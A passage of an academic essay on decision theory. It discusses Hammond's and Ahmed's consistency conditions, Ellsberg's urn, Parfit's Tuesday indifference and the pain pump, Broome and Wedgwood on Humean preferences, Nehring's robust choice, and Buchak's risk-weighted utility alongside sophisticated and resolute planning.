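C*(T) = C(T*).

The outcomes an agent might reach must then be exactly those they would accept in a straight choice, whatever the shape of the tree. Hammond calls this consequentialism. It is stronger than the consequentialism of the urn game, which requires only that past choices and missed outcomes not influence a decision.

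The three trees in the table show why circular preferences fail Hammond's condition. The trees contain the same outcomes, so the condition requires that the agent be able to end up with the same ones in each. But an agent with circular preferences can end up with only $0 or $4 in the first tree, $4 or $2 in the second, and $2 or $0 in the third, so no outcome is possible in all three. Hammond showed that his condition, together with the requirement that the agent ignore the rest of the tree when making later choices, implies transitive preferences, a form of the sure-thing principle, and the corresponding principle for known probabilities.

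Ahmed argues that an agent can break Hammond's condition and have no reason to care. A committee must appoint one of three equally suitable candidates, a, b and c, and its only aim is a suitable appointment. The personnel department insists on eliminating one candidate first. The committee eliminates whoever comes last in the alphabet and then picks at random, so it can appoint a or b but never c. In a straight choice it would have accepted any of them. The committee breaks Hammond's condition but satisfies Ahmed's. The procedure may be unfair to c, but fairness wasn't the committee's aim, and it is certain to appoint someone suitable.

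The two conditions differ only when an agent would accept more than one outcome. If C(T*) has a single member, an agent who never leaves C(T*) must reach that member. Ahmed's tolerance of circular preferences therefore depends on agents who would accept any of several outcomes.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the equality in terms of regret. He divides the available outcomes into regrettable ones, which the agent could have known in advance it was a mistake to choose, and acceptable ones. The agent's behaviour must be able to lead to every acceptable outcome and to no regrettable one. But an agent can avoid every regrettable outcome without being able to reach every acceptable one, as the committee does. Avoiding regret therefore supports Ahmed's condition but not the equality, which needs a further argument. Hammond (1992),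 in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, argues for it on the grounds that the structure of a tree should make no difference unless it affects the consequences. The committee can reply that it doesn't mind which suitable candidate the structure favours.

### Applying the condition to the urn

An appendix to *Rational choice* sketches how the same condition would apply when chance events occur. The result of a plan is then a list of prizes, one for each state of the world, like the payoff lists for the urn. T* contains every list that the agent could secure by following some plan, and C(T*) contains the lists they would choose in advance.

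Ahmed uses the extended condition to test a principle close to Savage's sure-thing principle. He describes two trees in which the agent first learns which of two events has occurred. One event brings a fixed prize, and the other brings a choice between two prizes. Only the fixed prize differs between the trees. An agent who breaks the principle wants to make one choice in the first tree and the opposite choice in the second. But the later choice is the same in both, so either option may lead to an unwanted result in one of the trees. The condition therefore rules out breaking the principle.

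Ahmed's argument extends to the two versions of Ellsberg's urn game, though he does not discuss the urn himself. Yellow pays 10 in one version and 0 in the other. Bets on black and red replace the two prizes in Ahmed's argument. Payoffs are listed in the order black, red, yellow.

| Later choice | Result if yellow pays 10 | Result if yellow pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | (10, 0, 10), unwanted | (10, 0, 0), wanted |
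| Bet on red | (0, 10, 10), wanted | (0, 10, 0), unwanted |

The table shows what an agent with Ellsberg's preferences wants in advance. C must permit black or red at the later choice. If it permits black, the agent fails the condition in the first tree. If it permits red, they fail it in the second. Like the earlier conflict between the two versions, this result doesn't depend on the maxmin rule. It doesn't depend on dominance either, since (10, 0, 10) is better than (0, 10, 10) if the ball is black. An agent can therefore fail the condition without making a dominated series of choices.

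Ahmed finds it odd that his definition requires the sure-thing principle, which is far from obvious, but apparently not transitivity. The difference may come from how the agent reaches the later choice. Someone with circular preferences can use an earlier choice to avoid a later one that would turn out badly. In the two urn trees, the colour of the ball leads the agent to the later choice, and they have no earlier decision that could prevent this. Ahmed has not proved that circular preferences still pass his test when trees contain chance events, and he warns of possible difficulties.

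### What the later choice ignores

In the urn argument, the bet on black or red counts as the same choice in both trees, because C depends only on what lies ahead. This assumption is the consequentialism of the urn game. Ahmed doesn't argue for it, since it follows from how he defines trees and choice functions.

Hammond states the assumption explicitly as an axiom he calls consistency in continuation subtrees. It requires a rule of behaviour to recommend the same thing at a choice point whether we treat that point as part of the full tree or as the start of a smaller one. He considers this almost a tautology, because an agent who has reached the point faces only what remains of the tree. An earlier recommendation has no force unless the agent remembers it as a resolution that matters. In that case, he says, the consequences should include the resolution and whether the agent kept it.

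Without the assumption, Ellsberg's agent can get what they want in both trees. A resolute chooser does this, and so does an agent who adjusts their beliefs as Hanany and Klibanoff propose. A critic can't show either of them a result they didn't want. So by Ahmed's own account of what could persuade an agent, only people whose later choices ignore the rest of the tree have a reason to follow the sure-thing principle. The wine example relies on the assumption too, because a guest who takes one glass and then stops as planned gets what they wanted, even if they would choose two glasses over one on any other occasion.

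Hammond's suggestion about resolutions keeps the axiom but makes it much less demanding. If losing a bet after keeping a resolution is a different consequence from losing it after breaking one, the agent no longer faces the same choice in the two trees and may bet differently in each. Hammond admits that a broad enough notion of consequence turns his consequentialism into a tautology. He would rather people argue about which consequences are relevant. In the urn case, they would have to settle whether losing a bet on black is a different outcome when yellow would have paid 10.

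### Whether wanting to bind oneself shows a fault

Siniscalchi's sophisticated agent fails the condition because they keep Ellsberg's preferences and make later choices without regard to the rest of the decision tree. When yellow pays 10, the agent wants to bet on red but knows they will bet on black, so they would accept an offer to commit them to betting on red. Ahmed expects a foresighted agent who fails the condition to behave this way. But Siniscalchi's agent has already studied the conflict and kept the preferences without feeling shame.

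Gilboa's remark and Ahmed's definition therefore give different answers about this agent. The agent still has the same preferences after the preaching, so the preferences are rational on Gilboa's account, but the agent's pattern of choice is irrational on Ahmed's definition. Ahmed could reply that he said the agent would have a reason to change, that this reason may not be enough to make them change, and that their wish to bind themselves shows they recognise it.

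Siniscalchi would not accept this reading of the wish to bind oneself. He points out that the agent's earlier preference is about which bet to be committed to and the later one is about which bet to make, and that dynamic consistency is the further assumption that these preferences agree. When Ahmed's critic says that nothing is stopping the agent from getting what they want, the agent can answer that they cannot make the later choice now. C(T*) describes what they would pick if they could commit themselves, but the tree includes no option to commit.

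He also appeals to Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's work on how people choose between menus. Someone may prefer a menu of mints to a menu of mints and cigarettes because they expect either to give in to the cigarettes or to find resisting them an effort. Throwing the cigarettes away is then the best choice available. Siniscalchi argues that the wish to commit oneself under ambiguity has the same formal justification.

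This shows that binding oneself can be rational, but a sensible precaution may still guard against one's own mistake. Ahmed counts Ulysses among the agents who have foresight but fail the condition. It would be strange to criticise Ulysses for having himself tied to the mast, but Ahmed's criticism applies to the whole pattern of choice, which includes what Ulysses would do on hearing the song if he were not tied up.

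Ahmed's proof does not cover committing to a move in order to influence an opponent, because the binding it describes adds no outcome and influences nobody else. An agent who needs this kind of binding must expect to do something later that they object to now.

The objection doesn't show which of the two attitudes is mistaken. The guest could meet the condition in this tree either by wanting two glasses in the first place or by becoming willing to stop at one. The condition also gives the agent at the urn a reason to change something, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein need a reason to change the aversion to ambiguity in particular. If all of an agent's choices fit together, the condition gives them no reason to change, however strange their aims. This is true even of someone who has never cared about pain on a Tuesday.

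## The non-Humean view that the right answer matters more

On the non-Humean view, there are facts or reasons about how to treat pain, time, risk and ambiguity, and a person can miss them even if their choices are consistent. Someone who has never cared about pain that falls on a Tuesday may choose with perfect consistency, but most people would think something had gone badly wrong, and the non-Humean agrees. An agent who finds that their preferences lead to a dominated result should look for those reasons. Embarrassment may prompt the search, but it is at most evidence of a mistake.

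A carpenter who measures a shelf twice and gets two different figures could make them agree by changing either one, but the shelf will fit only if the figure they keep is correct. Non-Humeans think that preferences, too, can be consistent but wrong. Some also think that consistency is sometimes worth giving up, because an agent's reasons may support choices that break one of the usual axioms. Someone could agree that consistency is not enough but still hold that rationality always requires it.

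A non-Humean also need not call everyone with mistaken preferences irrational. In *Rationality versus normativity* (2021), Broome argues that whether people are rational depends only on their minds, while whether they do what they ought to do also depends on facts outside their minds. A patient who takes a pill from a mislabelled bottle may be rational, even though they ought not to take it.

### Preferences held for no reason

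The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his welfare today and on every future day except Tuesdays. He would pay in advance for an anaesthetic for an operation next Monday but not for one next Tuesday, however painful the operation or cheap the anaesthetic. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays and knows that the pain will feel just as bad then.

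*Rational choice* quotes Parfit's verdict: "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational." His objection is that the day of the week has nothing to do with how much pain matters, and it holds whether or not the man will be worse off by his own standards.

Ahmed answers that lacking a reason to keep a preference is different from having a reason to change it. He prefers avocado to broccoli for no reason he can give, but pointing that out would not change his taste. Parfit might say that the timing of pain should not be a matter of taste. Ahmed replies that a person could keep violating this "should" without ever going wrong by their own standards.

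The comparison with food is not quite fair to Parfit. Someone who likes avocado more will enjoy eating it more, which is a good reason to choose it. The man who disregards Tuesdays has no similar reason for his preference, because disregarding his agony on Tuesday won't make it any milder. But this reply assumes that how an experience feels can give someone a reason to avoid it whether or not they now care about it, and a Humean will deny that.

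### The pain pump

The man seems open to a more familiar criticism if he does care about Tuesday's pain once Tuesday arrives. Ahmed constructs a "pain pump" for him. As of Sunday, he is due to suffer 5 units of pain on Tuesday afternoon and 5 on Wednesday afternoon. Let Δ be a small positive amount of pain.

| | Tuesday's pain | Wednesday's pain |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 5 |
| After an exchange on Monday | 6 + 2Δ | 4 |
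| After an exchange on Tuesday morning | 5 + Δ | 5 + Δ |

On Monday someone offers to remove 1 unit of pain from Wednesday in return for 1 + 2Δ more on Tuesday. He accepts, since he doesn't yet care about Tuesday. On Tuesday morning someone offers to remove 1 + Δ from that afternoon in return for 1 + Δ more on Wednesday. If he accepts this too, he suffers more on both days than if he had refused both offers. For example, if Δ is 0.1 and he starts with 5 units on each day, the first trade leaves him with 6.2 on Tuesday and 4 on Wednesday, and the second leaves him with 5.1 on each.

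The second exchange is even, so on Tuesday he is indifferent to it and might refuse. If the seller instead makes a slightly better offer, removing 1.15 from Tuesday and adding 1.1 to Wednesday, he strictly prefers to accept. He finishes with 5.05 and 5.1, which is still worse on both days than where he started.

Ahmed denies that this supports Parfit. The pump works because the man's preferences on Monday differ from his preferences on Tuesday, so it is at most an argument against holding one set after the other. Someone who is indifferent to Tuesdays even on Tuesdays, which the philosopher Sharon Street calls Consistent Tuesday Indifference, would accept Monday's offer and refuse Tuesday's. The pump also doesn't depend on a lack of reasons, since a person with excellent reasons for both sets of preferences would be just as exploitable if the sets conflicted.

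This reply works against anyone who hoped to prove Parfit's point by appealing to exploitation. But the numbers also illustrate why non-Humeans think consistency is not enough. The consistent man avoids exploitation, but he suffers 6.2 units of pain on Tuesday and 4 on Wednesday, or 10.2 in total. The man who accepted both of Ahmed's exchanges suffers 5.1 twice, which is the same total.

The pump gives its victim a reason to change his preferences, but he could remove the conflict either by caring in advance about pain on Tuesdays or by no longer caring about it when Tuesday comes. If pain matters on every day, only the first change would help him, and the second could make his life much worse. Suppose the dentist also sells the anaesthetic on the day. The inconsistent man turns it down on Monday, but changes his mind on Tuesday morning and buys it. A man who has stopped caring about Tuesday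 pain altogether never buys it and goes through the operation in agony. If the inconsistent man can't bring himself to care in advance, he does better to remain inconsistent.

### Which differences between outcomes matter

Broome (1993) argues in *Can a Humean be moderate?* that Humeans cannot rely on consistency alone, because consistency has no content until someone decides which differences between outcomes it is rational to care about. He distinguishes two kinds of Humean, both of whom think that no single preference is irrational. Moderate Humeans, unlike extreme ones, also think that some sets of preferences are irrational together, for instance if they run in a circle or if someone prefers the means to a worse result over the means to a better one.

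Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out the argument through Broome's example of Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. His preferences seem to be circular. But Maurice says that staying at home to avoid the mountains would make him look like a coward, while staying at home instead of visiting Rome would not. He therefore has four outcomes in mind, and he ranks them as follows, from best to worst:

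1. staying at home when the alternative was Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering

This ranking is transitive, and Maurice's explanation seems reasonable. But anyone can explain away any circle of preferences in the same way. Transitivity restricts an agent only when the same outcome appears in more than one comparison. If every outcome includes a description of what the agent turned down, no outcome appears twice, so no choice between two options can conflict with any other.

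Broome considers two ways to stop it. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to allow any distinction but require the agent to be indifferent between outcomes when nothing justifies a preference. Under either rule, Maurice would not count as irrational if it is rational to mind looking like a coward, but someone whose only reason for distinguishing the outcomes was that the alternative had a longer name would. But each rule implies that certain preferences are irrational in themselves, which a Humean cannot accept. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean must "either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

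The philosopher James Dreier tried to rescue the moderate position by asking Maurice what he cares about. If Maurice had not noticed that his preferences were circular, or does not care which alternative he turns down by staying at home, his preferences are irrational after all. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer staying at home, when Rome was the alternative, to mountaineering. Mamou objects that, for some people, Dreier is testing the wrong option. Mauricette has the same three preferences as Maurice, but because visiting Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. She can fail Dreier's test although her explanation is as good as Maurice's. Dreier could extend the test to every distinction an agent might draw, but agents would then have to answer many more questions about choices that nobody could face.

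Mamou argues in defence that standard decision theory starts from a description of the outcomes that includes everything that matters to the agent, without testing whether that description is legitimate. A moderate Humean can therefore apply transitivity to the outcomes as the agent sees them. This gives the axiom some content, since people who admit that they don't care about the differences between outcomes cannot use those differences to excuse intransitive preferences. But a coffee drinker with circular preferences can avoid violating transitivity by sincerely minding that they took one lump of sugar when three were on offer, and the Humean has no basis for telling them that this is a silly thing to mind.

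Critics of circular preferences therefore rely on more than logic. In his money-pump argument, Gustafsson allows only distinctions that it can be rational to care about, which is close to Broome's first rule. The usual Allais choices raise the same issue. Someone who takes Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after giving up a certain $500,000, and they may consider this worse than getting nothing from Gamble 4, where no money was guaranteed. If so, Savage's table leaves out a difference that matters to them, and choosing Gambles 1 and 4 no longer violates the sure-thing principle. The strength of this defence depends on whether the difference is worth caring about, which the principle does not settle.

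### Preference or goodness

If rationality depends on what is worth caring about, a theory of choice could start from that instead of from preferences. Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* recommends this approach. He accepts that rational choices maximise the expectation of some value. The account he calls neo-Humean takes this value to be utility, which measures how strongly the agent prefers one thing to another. He defends a neo-Aristotelian account, in which the value is a kind of goodness that the agent can be wrong about.

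Wedgwood tries to show that the neo-Humean account fails on its own terms, rather than simply asking why our preferences should have authority over what we do. He argues that nothing people ordinarily call a preference is both bound by the axioms and useful to the theory.

Preferring something may mean liking it more. But even perfectly rational people have conflicting likings. They may enjoy a friend's company because she is witty and dislike it because she is callous. These feelings give no single ranking, so the axioms do not apply to them.

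Preferring something may also mean being ready to choose it. Wedgwood tests this with an example of Broome's, in which someone is deciding between a career in the army and one in the church. Neither seems better, and either would be a reasonable choice. Then a second army career becomes available that is the same as the first except for an extra $500 in salary. It is clearly better than the first army career but not clearly better than the church, so the first army career is no longer a reasonable choice, while the church still is. The person has come to prefer the church to the first army career only because a third option appeared, and no fixed utilities for the options can represent this change.

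The remaining possibility is that a preference is a judgement about which option is better. This judgement cannot simply be a belief that one option is probably better. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that treatment A is better than B, but only by 1 unit, and a 49 per cent chance that B is better by 100. B has the higher expected goodness, by 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 1 = 48.49, so the patient should choose B. Rankings by expected goodness satisfy the axioms, provided the agent's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. But then the agent's beliefs about goodness guide the choice, and Wedgwood concludes that preference and utility play no further role.

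A Humean could reply that ranking options by expected goodness is compatible with their view. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, says that Humeans and their opponents should both accept that a rational person desires things to the extent of their expected goodness. They disagree about whether the goodness is there for the agent to discover or only reflects what the agent wants.

Wedgwood's proposal also gives limited guidance. He thinks it can be rational to take 100 units of some ordinary good for certain over an even chance of 0 or 201, although the gamble has the higher expectation, at 100.5. Rational agents therefore maximise the expectation of "choiceworthiness", a special kind of goodness suited to the theory of rational choice, rather than that of ordinary goodness. Wedgwood says that explaining choiceworthiness fully will take much more work. Until that work is done,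 an agent with Ellsberg's preferences can say that bets with known odds are more choiceworthy, and the theory contains no reply.

### Giving up consistency for robustness

Nehring's more definite account of how to choose when the odds are unknown requires breaking a consistency condition. He explains it with a version of Pascal's wager in which Blaise must decide whether to live a religious life.

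| | God exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|
| Secular life | −10 | 0 |
| Religious life | 9 | −1 |

The religious life has the higher expected utility if the chance that God exists is above 5 per cent. Blaise thinks 10 per cent and 0 are both reasonable estimates, so he cannot say which life is better. He is drawn to the religious life and chooses it.

Now suppose there are more than twenty faiths, each with a jealous god. Following the right one is worth 9 if its god exists, and following the wrong one is worth −11. Blaise has no evidence favouring any of them. If one of m gods exists, picking a faith at random is worth −11 + 20/m on average. When m is greater than 20, this is less than the −10 he would get from a secular life, so a secular life is better whether or not a god exists. If Blaise instead settles on one faith, he acts as if its god had at least a 5 per cent chance of existing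 and the others had less, but he has no grounds for this. He therefore chooses the secular life.

Nehring calls this a robust choice, meaning one that avoids arbitrariness and takes every reasonable estimate into account. But suppose a government bans every faith except one. Under choice consistency, removing options Blaise did not choose should make no difference, so he should still choose the secular life. Nehring thinks this would be a mistake, because Blaise's argument against each faith depended on other faiths having an equal claim.

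A more abstract example has a complete reversal. There are three possible states of the world, and the agent knows nothing about which is actual. Across these states, the safe option yields (0, 0, 0) and the bet yields (3, −2, −2).

| Other options available | Robust choice |
|---|---|
| (−2, 3, −2) and (−2, −2, 3) | The safe option |
| (5, −5, −5) | The bet |

In the first row, the agent has no reason to pick one of the three bets over the others, and an even lottery among them loses a third of a unit on average in every state. In the second row, subtracting the bet's payoffs from every option turns the safe option into (−3, 2, 2), the bet into (0, 0, 0) and the remaining option into (2, −3, −3). An agent who knows nothing has no more reason to expect the first state than to expect that one of the other two will occur. An even lottery between the safe option and the remaining option loses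 half a unit on average in every state, so the agent chooses the bet. This assumes that subtracting the same payoffs from every option should not change the choice.

Nehring defends the reversal by distinguishing a judgement that an option is best from a judgement that choosing it has the best support. An apple does not become better or worse when a mango replaces a banana in the basket. But the support for choosing it depends on the alternatives, and an agent needs to think about support only when they can no longer tell which option is better.

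This is a reason to give up only one kind of consistency. Nehring keeps the independence axiom, which plays a similar role to the sure-thing principle, and gives up completeness, the requirement that an agent be able to rank any two options. In each of Ellsberg's pairs, some reasonable estimates favour one bet and some favour the other. Nehring tentatively proposes a rule under which an agent in this position would toss a coin. He regards ambiguity aversion as only semi-rational, the result of giving up independence to get choice consistency.

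Nehring's argument also counts against Maya, who responded to the urn by treating the three colours as equally likely. Nehring argues that a single set of probabilities cannot represent real ignorance, because it depends on how one describes the possibilities. Maya knows that 30 of the 90 balls are black and that the other 60 are red or yellow. If she learned that yellow balls could be light or dark, by the same reasoning she would divide those 60 equally among red, light yellow and dark yellow. Her probability for red would then fall from 30/90 to 20/90. Her new preferences were consistent and she was content with them, but on this view they rested on a bad argument.

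But robustness does not remove the danger in the urn game. Suppose an agent enters, learns that the ball is not yellow and tosses a coin to choose between black and red. This pays (5, 5, 10) on average. If they had instead tossed the coin at the start to choose between taking X and entering to bet on red, and kept to the result, they would have averaged (5.5, 5.5, 10.5), which is better for every colour. Nehring says incomplete preferences avoid the dynamic inconsistency of ambiguity aversion, but an agent with them still needs to plan.

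### How anyone could know the right answer

Humeans can ask how an agent could find the right answer except by reflecting. If reflection is the only way, the two views might seem to recommend the same thing. The best reply is that reflection can help us find the right answer without being what makes it right. We check a sum by adding it again, but our satisfaction with the total doesn't make it correct. If reflection is only a method, Maya has a reason to look for arguments she has missed and to ask people who disagree with her, even once she feels settled.

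Attitudes to risk are harder to check than sums, though. Two people who disagree about a total can count the coins, but Savage and Allais had no such way to settle their disagreement. Philosophers often test theories of choice against intuitions about particular cases instead. For example, causal decision theory tells agents to choose the act they expect to have the best effects. Andy Egan objected to it with the case of a man who would like to press a button that kills all psychopaths, but is confident that only a psychopath would press it. The theory can tell him to press it, and Egan reports that almost everyone finds pressing it irrational.

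Ahmed objects that a committed follower of the theory can admit that pressing is counterintuitive and ask why that matters. A non-Humean should concede that the intuition alone is not proof, but it may still be evidence, especially if people with different theories share it and nobody can explain it away. But intuitions about ambiguity conflict, so an agent may have to act without knowing the right answer, even if there is one.

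### Reasons that leave an agent unmoved

Even if the right answer exists, the man who disregards Tuesdays may hear it and be unmoved. Ahmed wants a theory of rationality to supply reasons that would move him. But Ahmed calls this approach "obviously open to question" and does not defend it. A non-Humean can reply that someone may have a reason and be unmoved by it, just as a fact can be good evidence for something that a person refuses to believe.

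Humeans need a similar reply too. *What's Special about Humeanism* points out that people sometimes have no motivation to do what they have most reason to do, even when they judge that they have most reason to do it. A depressed person may want to recover, know that seeing a doctor would help, and still feel no inclination to go. Humeans can say at most that people are motivated by their reasons insofar as they are practically rational, and non-Humeans can say that too.

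A Humean can also say that the man has a reason to care about Tuesday. Critics often object that Humean theories give people too few reasons, since it seems that the man should avoid the agony whatever he wants. Schroeder (2007), in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, argues that the force of this objection depends on what he calls Proportionalism, roughly the thesis that stronger desires make for weightier reasons. A Humean who rejects this thesis could say that even a faint desire gives the man a weighty reason to buy the anaesthetic. They would still need to find some desire of his that the anaesthetic serves, whereas Parfit thinks the pain itself gives the man a reason to buy it.

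### Embarrassment as evidence

If embarrassment is evidence and not the standard, its value depends on how much more often people feel it when they have made a mistake than when they have not. In symbols,

odds of a mistake after the reaction = odds before × P(reaction | mistake) / P(reaction | no mistake).

Suppose a careful analysis embarrasses 80 per cent of people who have made a mistake and 20 per cent of those who have not. Someone who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that they had made a mistake should raise that estimate to 80 per cent if the analysis embarrasses them and lower it to 20 per cent if it does not. If they are in front of an audience that would embarrass 80 per cent of each group, their embarrassment should not change their estimate.

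Regret or embarrassment is most informative when the person can name a step in their reasoning that they no longer accept. For example, someone who notices that they judged snow on Monday more likely than snow this week can say exactly what they overlooked. People learn much less from merely feeling foolish when a professor points out that their choices break an axiom, because the axiom may be wrong.

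A person's lack of embarrassment is weak evidence that he has made no mistake if the suspected mistake would also affect whether he is embarrassed. The man who is consistently indifferent to Tuesdays will not be embarrassed by his agony on Tuesday, because he doesn't care about it. We would expect this whether or not he is making a mistake. The victim of the pain pump will probably be embarrassed at having suffered more on both days for nothing, but he can't tell from this which of his attitudes to change.

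Embarrassment can also lead someone away from the right answer. A person who follows Nehring's advice will choose the safe option over the bet from one menu and do the reverse from another. Seeing the two choices side by side, they may feel as uncomfortable as Savage did about circular preferences. If Nehring is right, they have nothing to correct, and they can explain why the other options on each menu affected their choice.

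## Keeping the preferences and changing how one plans

An agent who plays the urn game naively ends up 1 worse off than they would have been with X, whatever the colour of the ball. They can avoid this loss and still be averse to unknown odds, either by foreseeing that they would switch to black or by stopping themselves from switching.

The table compares the results under the maxmin rule with the full set of assignments. In the third row, someone charges the agent 2 to hold them to a bet on red.

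| Agent | What they do | Black | Red | Yellow | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Enters, then bets on black | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| Sophisticated | Takes X | 11 | 1 | 11 | 4.33 |
| Sophisticated, with a binding offer | Pays 2, enters and bets on red | −2 | 8 | 8 | 4.67 |
| Resolute | Enters and bets on red | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

The sophisticated agent avoids a dominated plan by taking X, because no other plan in the game is better than X for every colour. But X is worth less to them than the 6.67 they could have if they were able to commit to red, so they would pay up to 2.33 to commit. Commitment is worth less when there is less ambiguity. If the agent is sure that the urn has between 20 and 40 red balls, they would pay at most 0.11 to commit.

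An agent who pays 2 ends up 2 worse off than a resolute agent, whatever the colour. Whether this counts against the agent who pays depends on whether the free plan was available to them. Philosophers have argued about that question most directly in a dispute about risk.

### Which plans are open to an agent

The philosopher Lara Buchak holds that rational people may give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know all the probabilities. Her theory ranks options by risk-weighted expected utility. If the possible outcomes of an option, from worst to best, are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, its value is

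u(x₁) + r(p₂) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(pₙ) × (u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)),

where pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better, and r represents the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, discusses an agent called Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p². Rhoda values an even chance of 100 or nothing at 0.25 × 100 = 25.

Rhoda can have the usual Allais preferences. Suppose $500,000 is worth 100 to her and $2,500,000 is worth 200. She then values Gamble 1, the certain $500,000, at 100 and Gamble 2 at 99.01. She values Gamble 3 at 1.21 and Gamble 4 at 2.00.

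The philosopher Briggs objected that such an agent will sometimes choose a dominated strategy even with foresight. Suppose that before Rhoda chooses between Gambles 1 and 2, someone offers to tell her whether the winning ticket is numbered 11 or lower, and adds a bonus worth 0.5 if she listens. If the number is 12 or higher, the gambles pay the same. If it is 11 or lower, Gamble 2 gives her ten chances in eleven of the larger prize. She values that chance at (10/11)² × 200 = 165.29, so she would choose Gamble 2. Because she foresees this, she values listening the same as Gamble 2 with the bonus, at 99.51. She values Gamble 1 at 100, so she refuses to listen and takes Gamble 1. Her choice is dominated, because listening and still taking Gamble 1 would have left her 0.5 better off whichever ticket won.

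Briggs argues that this better plan was available, since Rhoda could have performed each step of it. A plan can be available to an agent even if they can never choose all of it at once. Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a plan when an available one dominates it, and that a naive Rhoda would do so. But she denies that the better plan was available to a sophisticated Rhoda.

Buchak's reason is that sophisticated choice only makes sense on the time-slice view, which treats an agent as a series of momentary selves related to each other much as different people are. On this view, Rhoda can influence her later self by setting up rewards, removing options or cultivating a desire to honour past wishes, but she can't make that self's choices. On the holistic view, a single agent lasts through time and chooses whole plans. Listening and then taking Gamble 1 is then an option for Rhoda,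 and she has no reason to treat her later choice as already settled. She should choose that plan and stick to it. Buchak's critics need to explain why an agent should predict her later choices as if they were someone else's, yet take the blame for them as her own.

Buchak tests the time-slice view by treating Rhoda as two people with the same tastes, one who decides whether to listen and one who then chooses the gamble. Both prefer Gamble 1 with the bonus to Gamble 1 alone. They miss out on the bonus because the second person would prefer Gamble 2 after hearing that the number is low, and the first person knows this. Game theorists usually call such a result unfortunate without calling either player irrational. On a minority view, the players should agree on a joint plan and each do their part, and a Rhoda who did so would get the bonus.

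This answers the charge that Rhoda chooses badly from the plans open to her, though Buchak admits that someone who accepts her theory can't accept both sophisticated choice and requirements of rationality that apply to an agent over time. The time-slice view also blurs the difference between planning and revising preferences, because if Rhoda cultivates a desire to honour past wishes, she changes what her later self wants.

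Briggs also objects that Rhoda will find it harder to simplify ordinary decisions. An expected utility maximiser can work out the value of one part of a problem and use it whatever happens elsewhere, but for Rhoda that value may depend on the rest of the problem. In Briggs's example, someone is considering buying a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping. Buchak replies that Rhoda can still consider the cursed and uncursed cases separately, because every cursed outcome is worse than every uncursed one. But she can't separate the cases with a topping from those without. So someone who keeps preferences like Rhoda's has more need to plan and will find planning harder.

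### Judging each moment separately

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, defends the time-slice view by asking what rationality is for. If rationality is supposed to guide you, its requirements must depend on what you believe and want. Hedden argues that your options must also depend on your beliefs and desires, and that they must be things you can do and believe you can do. Only the decisions you can make now meet these conditions.

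A series of choices is therefore never rational or irrational as a whole. If someone's preferences lead them to act to their own disadvantage over time, this doesn't show that the preferences are irrational. Hedden's view still allows some criticism of the naive agent in the urn game. If they had good evidence at the start that they would switch to black, they should have expected to switch and taken X. But if they reasonably expected to bet on red, they made no mistake at any moment.

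Many people will find this hard to believe, because some series of choices seem plainly foolish. In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Doody (2019) describes someone who pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and then another nickel to swap back. Doody tries to explain why this looks irrational even if no requirement of rationality applies across time.

He compares two game shows. In the first, box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put a $50 voucher in box B. You then change your mind, take box A and lose the voucher. In the second show, the holidays are a cruise and a stay on a ranch, and you don't know which box contains which. You prefer the ranch, and a die roll has given it a five in six chance of being in box B, so you put the voucher there. You then learn that the ranch is in box A, so you take that box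 and lose the voucher.

You could have had the same holiday and $50 more in either show, but only the first series of choices seems irrational. Doody thinks this is because in the first show you missed a chance to hide your misfortune. If you had taken box B, you would have looked like someone who knew what they wanted and got it. In the second show, everyone would have seen that the die went against you, whichever box you took. Doody thinks that because people depend on others, they have come to want to tell flattering but plausible stories about themselves. We want to seem like good teammates, who don't keep changing their minds.

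Doody does not discuss the urn game, but his account fits it well. Once the naive agent has entered and learned that the ball is not yellow, a bet on red is consistent with a story in which entering was sensible. A bet on black shows that entering was a mistake, since X would have paid more whatever the ball's colour.

Embarrassment can then be connected to a reason without being evidence of faulty preferences. Before the bet, one of the agent's aims is to have a good story to tell, which gives them some reason to bet on red. In the worst case, black is worth 3.33 more than red at that point, so the story would have to be worth more than 3.33 to them for red to be the better choice. If it is, and they know this at the start, they can enter and expect to keep to red without paying anyone to hold them to it.

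If they bet on black anyway, they are embarrassed because they failed in this aim. Their embarrassment is weak evidence about whether they should give up their aversion to ambiguity, because they would feel it even if the aversion were reasonable. They could also satisfy the same wish by thinking of a better excuse, which would not improve their payoffs.

Doody leaves open whether there are requirements of rationality across time. People might want to seem consistent because consistency is part of being rational. But if his explanation is right, a series of choices would look foolish whether or not there is such a requirement, so the fact that it looks foolish is only weak evidence for one.

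### Keeping to the plan

The resolute agent does best in the urn game by the standards they had at the start. The objection is that they have to act against their present preference. After the news, they see that red might have no chance, but they bet on it anyway because of a plan they made when they knew less.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defends resolute choice by comparing an agent's earlier and later selves to people who can gain by cooperating. The plan can be a compromise between the preferences the agent has at different times, so it need not simply follow the earliest ones. This is a good argument in Rhoda's case because both of her selves prefer Gamble 1 with the bonus to Gamble 1 without it.

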